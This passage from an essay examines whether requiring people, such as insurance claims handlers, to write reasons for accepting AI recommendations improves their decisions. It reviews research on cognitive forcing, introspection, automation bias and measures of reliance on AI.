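Trials of training clinicians to catch common biases are less relevant to required reasoning prompts, because training depends on clinicians remembering to use what they learned. A required prompt interrupts them during a case, so it depends only on their taking the interruption seriously.

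Training has had mixed results. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a 2014 study by Sherbino and colleagues in which teaching medical students to use cognitive forcing strategies did not reduce their errors on computer-based cases. It also describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about cognitive errors diagnosed bipolar disorder in children more accurately. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* describes a less rigorous comparison in which final-year students who had studied biases also did better than those who hadn't.

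In both successful studies, the researchers wrote the test cases to trigger particular biases. Someone who has just learned about a bias may recognise a case built around it, but a claims handler's files don't contain such obvious triggers.

Doctors can also rush through a prompt given at the moment of decision. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, randomly assigned doctors and medical students to solve ten short cases with or without a checklist called SLOW. Before they could move on from each case, participants in the checklist group had to complete questions about whether they were sure, what was missing, whether the opposite might be true, and what the worst-case scenario was.

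The checklist made no detectable difference to accuracy. Participants who used it got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't. Error rates also didn't differ detectably between junior and senior doctors. But the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the checklist. The researchers had wanted about 168 participants but could analyse only 76 of their 300 recruits. Most of the others had quit early, and some had rushed through or entered nonsense.

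O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether even the remaining participants just clicked through the checklist, since those who had to fill it in didn't take significantly longer overall. When doctors and students thought aloud through the same cases in separate interviews, the checklist seemed to make some of them reconsider. Their plans became safer, though their first diagnoses didn't necessarily improve. An interviewer in the room would have made it harder to click through.

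A more successful prompt gave physicians information instead of asking them to reflect. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light combining ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half.

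The traffic light may have led physicians to think harder about doubtful recommendations, or they may just have trusted the light instead of ChatGPT. In that case, they would do badly whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. Either way, the light showed them which recommendations needed attention, which a blank reason box can't do.

### Too little effort or too little knowledge?

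Suppose two claims handlers approve payment for flood damage under a policy that excludes floods, and both enter "looks fine" as their reason. One never opened the policy, while the other read every page but didn't understand that the exclusion applied. Only the first was satisficing, because the second did her best and had nothing better to write.

The two handlers need different remedies. If the problem is too little effort, a bonus or a supervisor who reads the entries might help. If it is a lack of knowledge, these would only make a hard-working handler more anxious, and she would do better with training or a note explaining the exclusion. Neither the entry nor the wrong decision shows which problem a handler has.

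Some people fail to correct AI errors because of the effort involved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people labelling data with AI help corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work. The extra work didn't change what they knew, so some of them must have left errors they could have corrected.

Researchers disagree about whether biases or gaps in knowledge cause more diagnostic errors in medicine. O'Sullivan and Schofield argue that their cases didn't require advanced knowledge, but 98.6% of participants failed a case that tested whether they would consider how common a disease is. The study's interviews suggested that the checklist helped less with statistical problems than with the tendency to look only for evidence that supports a first guess. Asking "Are you sure?" won't teach a doctor how to combine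 a test result with the frequency of a disease.

Lack of knowledge can also cause lack of effort. The trainee in the earlier example had little reason to check because she would miss most of the errors anyway. If she learned to catch 80% of them for 1 unit of effort, checking would become worthwhile even if she cared no more about the result. A manager who saw only the change in her behaviour might think she had become more conscientious.

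Someone who lacks the one fact she needs to find an error could spend all afternoon on the file and still approve the payment. So one implication of Krosnick's formula, that extra motivation helps most when ability is low, can't be true of her.

### Do prompts only help people who know enough?

If a reasoning prompt mainly makes people use what they already know, it should help only when they know enough to spot the error. Students' knowledge gaps in Tao and colleagues' study provide some support for this, but the researchers didn't test what each student knew beforehand.

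The experiment by Xu and colleagues comes closer to comparing how an interruption affects experts and non-experts. They randomly assigned physicians and members of the public to give their own diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. The order had no detectable effect on final accuracy in either group. But the two groups did different tasks, and participants who saw the AI's advice first later had to reconsider with it hidden, so both conditions required a second look.

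The meal experiment doesn't settle the question either, because it compared people by their need for cognition, not their knowledge of food.

A better experiment would measure knowledge first and then randomize who gets the prompt. An insurer could test its handlers on twenty policy rules a few weeks beforehand, mixing in other questions to hide the test's purpose. A random half of the handlers would then have to write reasons for their decisions, while the rest made the same decisions without writing reasons. The researchers would plant recommendations that broke some of the rules, and include sound ones to check whether handlers were suspicious of recommendations in general.

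Suppose the handlers accepted flawed recommendations at these invented rates:

| | No prompt | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Handler knew the relevant rule | 50% | 20% |
| Handler didn't know it | 70% | 70% |

If acceptance of sound recommendations stayed the same, this would be strong evidence that the prompt works by making people use their knowledge. If the figure in the second row also fell, the prompt might be leading handlers to look up rules they didn't know, or to notice other signs of trouble. Most handlers would know some rules and not others, so the researchers could compare each person's decisions on both kinds of rule to avoid confusing knowledge with conscientiousness.

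Testing specific knowledge would measure expertise better than using job titles or years of service. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, also argues that they need to measure expertise in the task. Asking people how expert they feel isn't enough, because a confident handler may be wrong about the flood exclusion. The researchers could also teach each handler a random half of the rules, since the rules that fewer people know may also be harder to apply.

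The experiment might need many handlers. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, a study of 42 physicians, reports no significant difference in how much AI helped those of different seniority, but also reports that the study may have been too small to detect one. Suppose a prompt reduced errors by 20 points among people who knew the relevant rule and by 10 points among an equal number who didn't. If each group had different people, detecting that difference would take about nine times as many people as detecting the average reduction of 15 points. Comparing each handler's decisions on rules they know and rules they don't would reduce the number needed, but a trial barely large enough to show that a prompt works will usually be too small to determine whom it helps.

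## Does a poor written reason show a careless decision?

A survey researcher needs the answers themselves, so a respondent who rates her training at random has given the researcher nothing useful. A claims handler's job is to make decisions, and her written reason is a by-product. If she reads the file, checks the policy and correctly pays for a burst pipe, her decision is sound even if she types only "ok" as the reason.

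A claims handler who wants to get through the day's work may write poor reasons for careful decisions. Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a file and one more to explain her decision properly. Over 40 claims, the explanations would take 40 minutes, enough time to check four more files. A conscientious handler who falls behind will cut the writing before the checking, because the writing does nothing for the claimant. So the people who care most about their decisions may write some of the worst reasons, whereas survey respondents who care about the task should give better answers.

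This assumes that the handler finishes thinking before she starts typing. If she works out her view by writing it down, as learners may do when they explain a proof to themselves, she also thinks less when she writes less. A bad note can also do harm itself, because a claimant who appeals, or a developer trying to find out where the AI fails, needs to know why she decided as she did.

### Four combinations

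| | Careful decision | Careless decision |
|---|---|---|
| Good reason | A handler finds the flood exclusion in the policy, refuses the claim and quotes the clause | A handler clicks "Accept" without reading, then writes a fluent paragraph about storm damage to defend the click |
| Poor reason | An expert reads the whole file, phones the plumber and types "burst pipe" | A handler never opens the file and types "looks fine" |

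An auditor who saw only the text would misjudge both the fluent paragraph and the expert's two words. Misjudging the paragraph is more dangerous, because its fluency gives the auditor no reason to look further. The expert would probably only have to answer a few questions.

The more often careful people write poor reasons, the less a poor reason should make an auditor suspect carelessness. In an invented example, handlers decide 70 of 100 files carefully and 30 carelessly. They write poor reasons for 42 of the careful decisions and 27 of the careless ones. Careless decisions then account for 39% of the 69 poor reasons, which isn't much more than their 30% share of all files, but only 10% of the 31 good reasons. With these numbers, a good reason is fairly reassuring, but a poor one is weak evidence of carelessness.

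Real numbers of this kind are hard to find, even in the classroom experiment. Tao and colleagues analysed only what students wrote about the flawed suggestions, because whether a sound suggestion is useful depends on the writer's goals. Students often accepted flawed suggestions with a vague endorsement such as "worth adding". But they also accepted most of the sound suggestions, and if they used the same phrase just as often for those, the phrase doesn't indicate a mistake.

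Students also gave vague reasons for correct decisions. One student wrote that a national dataset could make the study more general but might be unnecessary in a short proposal, and could be included as future work. Others who called a suggestion unnecessary wrote only "I don't need it". Tao and colleagues accept that the short reasons could reflect equally careful evaluation.

What readers already know can also bias how they judge a written reason. The experiment's first author, who led the interpretation of the reasons, knew which flaw each suggestion contained and worried about crediting students with spotting flaws they hadn't mentioned. She therefore read the reasons by themselves, then alongside each student's draft and the AI's suggestion, and then returned to the reasons. An auditor who already knows that a payment was wrong may make the opposite error and take "looks fine" as proof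 that nobody checked it.

### Do people know why they decided?

People can give a detailed, sincere reason for a decision and still be wrong about what drove it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked about position directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

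They also discuss a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said this had helped and denied that the swinging cord had.

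Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices from general theories about what plausibly causes a choice, rather than from memory of making it. In one of their studies, 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, but some students' copies left out a passage about a baby's filthy crib. The passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage believed it had increased the extract's impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted much the same.

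If this is right, a handler who pays a claim mainly because the AI recommended it may sincerely write that the damage fits a burst pipe, because that seems like a good reason to pay. A colleague who had never seen the file might have guessed the same reason. Under the same theory, people report their reasons accurately when the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. A flood exclusion would meet both conditions, but an "Accept" button that was already highlighted probably wouldn't.

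The 1977 paper has drawn plenty of criticism. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Critics object that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics who cite the stockings confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might not know that the stockings' position swayed her but still know that she compared the fabrics.

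*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people can explain their choices. In the main studies, people made 100 choices between two rental homes, or between two films, that differed on nine features such as size or plot quality. They then rated how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices. The average correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films.

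About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. When everyone who relied on a single feature was excluded, the averages fell only slightly, to 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants also described their own choices more accurately than observers did, even though the observers had seen every choice. Participants were less accurate about the shortcuts they had used to combine the features.

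*Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* notes that people can report accurately on their own thinking by inference, without observing it directly. That may not matter to an insurer, as long as the report is accurate. But rating nine listed features after 100 similar choices is easier than explaining a decision on one file, and no AI was telling these people what to choose. The handler's reason may therefore be a reasonable guide to the facts she weighed but a poor one to how far the recommendation influenced her.

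### When giving reasons changes the decision

A required reasoning prompt is supposed to change decisions, but it doesn't always improve them. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to the MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it. The rest wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The ratings of students who hadn't analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for those who had.

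In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every feature of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less closely than the control group's. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to poor criteria, while evaluating every feature makes people judge the options as more alike. A reason box that asks for a thorough answer could cause the second problem. A handler who has to comment on eight aspects of each claim may find something good and something bad in every claim, and so get worse at telling sound recommendations from flawed ones.

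According to The MIT Press Reader, it is an overstatement to treat the famous jam result as proof that too much thinking is bad. Experts have a vocabulary for jam that students lack. Most of the students also tasted all five jams before explaining any of them, so they may have mixed up the tastes or relied on whatever was easiest to remember. In an early version, five people gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed better with the experts. Five people are far too few to rely on, but the result slightly favours asking for a reason while the file is still open rather than at the end of the day.

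It is also debatable whether moving away from expert opinion is a loss when the question is what someone likes. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that when thinking about reasons changes someone's attitude, the change needn't be harmful and the new attitude might even be better informed. But they argue that the change can have bad consequences, because people often form satisfactory preferences without being asked to think about their reasons.

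In other experiments, having to justify a judgement has made no difference to its quality. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* tested whether having to justify judgements makes people switch from comparing a case with similar past ones to combining the facts by a rule. That switch should have lowered accuracy in a task that depends on remembering similar cases and raised it in a task that depends on weighing separate facts. Participants had to justify their judgements on randomly selected trials. Neither their accuracy nor their strategy changed in either task, though they were less confident on the trials where they gave a justification. A less confident handler might recheck a file or rely more on the AI.

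Giving reasons also doesn't reliably protect people from framing effects, in which the same facts lead to different choices depending on the wording. In experiments, people who had to justify their choices were just as susceptible as those who didn't. People with a high need for cognition were no less susceptible than others, but they chose more consistently when they saw both wordings of the same problem. A handler who reads that 90% of similar claims are genuine may decide differently from one who reads that 10% are fraudulent, and a reason box probably won't help either of them notice the influence of the wording. Showing both figures might help some handlers.

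These results conflict less with the classroom and crowd work experiments than they first seem to, because the students and crowd workers whose decisions improved were judging text and could point to words on the page, whereas taste in jam is hard to put into words. A handler's work includes both kinds of judgement. A flood exclusion is a sentence in a policy, but her sense that someone staged a burglary may rest on a dozen small signs. If she has to justify every refusal, she might drop a good suspicion because she can't express it. Or she might base the refusal on something easy to write down, such as a missing receipt, and start refusing honest claimants who have lost theirs.

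### Reasons written by AI

Writing a long, fluent explanation used to take some time and attention, so an auditor could treat length as a rough sign of effort. A chatbot can now produce one in seconds. In Xu and Malkin's drone survey, the suspected chatbot answers were much longer than the rest, and far more common on one recruitment website than on the other.

There is less evidence about people who use decision tools. In the experiment by Tao and colleagues, 59 of the 129 students in the main comparison said they had used AI while drafting their proposals, mostly to improve the writing, though two had it generate the whole essay. Nobody asked them whether they had used it for their reasons. Some students who accepted a flawed suggestion repeated the AI's argument for it, so a tool's explanation can end up in the reason box. But these students may have read the argument and found it convincing,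 which someone who pastes it need not have done.

The earlier example can show how chatbots might affect an auditor's judgement. Suppose careless handlers start using a chatbot and submit good-looking reasons for 24 of their 30 files, up from 3, while careful handlers still write their own. Then suppose careful handlers start using it too, and submit good-looking reasons for 56 of their 70 files.

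| | Careless share of poor reasons | Careless share of good reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone writes their own | 39% | 10% |
| Only careless handlers use a chatbot | 13% | 46% |
| Everyone uses a chatbot equally | 30% | 30% |

If only careless handlers use a chatbot to write their reasons, an auditor who investigates short entries will mostly question handlers who decided carefully. If all handlers use one, good and poor reasons are equally likely to come from careless decisions, so the quality of the writing doesn't help the auditor find those decisions. Software that detected AI-written text wouldn't solve this, because a handler may decide carefully and then have a chatbot write the reason.

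An auditor can still learn something from details the AI didn't have. The doctor who explained an override with "home BP excellent" used three words, but they referred to readings from the patient's home. A handler might note what the plumber told her on the phone. A chatbot could invent such a detail, but the auditor can check it by calling the plumber.

### Measuring whether people engaged

Text quality is only one of several measures that an experimenter or employer could use.

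| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Text quality | Whether the entry would help a later reader | Whether the writer studied the file before deciding |
| Time spent | That someone who took one second didn't read the file | Whether someone who took five minutes was reading |
| Opening of sources | That the handler never opened the policy | Whether she read it or understood it |
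| Acceptance of planted errors | How often people catch the kinds of error planted | Whether they caught them for the right reasons |
| Final accuracy | How good the decisions are | How much the handler contributed to them |

Time and source logs are most useful for ruling out engagement, but speed can also reflect skill, as with the very experienced radiologists who read brain scans faster than their juniors and resisted more of the AI's false alarms. A handler who knows the standard policy by heart doesn't need to open it. And if she learns that her employer counts openings, she can open and close every policy, which takes even less effort than typing a reason.

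Researchers who study reliance on AI mostly measure the decisions themselves. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviewed 22 experiments and found that final accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16. Eight experiments recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. As the review points out, neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Thirteen experiments measured overreliance, but that measure is also incomplete, since someone may reject bad advice only because she already held a different view.

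Ten of the experiments tried to close the gap with two measures from 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the right answer when she starts out wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her answer when she starts out right and the AI is wrong. In the Swedish study of eardrum photographs, relative AI reliance was 51% and relative self-reliance was 46%.

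To calculate these figures, researchers have to collect people's own answers before showing them the AI's, and 20 of the 22 experiments did so. But answering first is a cognitive forcing function. An experiment that tested a reason box this way would test it on people whose thinking had already been interrupted, so the result might not apply to a tool that shows its recommendation straight away. Tao and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the suggestions immediately, but they then couldn't tell which flawed suggestions a student would have rejected without thinking about them. The review also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so these measures have had little use with professionals.

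Testing people with planted errors doesn't require a prior answer, and catching the errors is difficult to fake. An employer could plant some in live work if it stopped the resulting payments. It would need to include enough sound recommendations to notice if people just became suspicious. It would also need to be careful about judging individuals on a few planted errors. Suppose a handler who checks her files catches 60% of planted errors and a colleague who skims catches 30%. With ten planted errors each, there is a 17% chance that the careful handler will catch four or fewer, and a 15% chance that the skimmer will catch five or more.

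The employer could also use planted errors to check whether poor reasons go with careless decisions in its own office, by comparing the reasons handlers wrote when they caught an error with those they wrote when they missed one. If two-word reasons are equally common in both groups, a supervisor who sends them back will get longer entries but has no grounds to expect better decisions.
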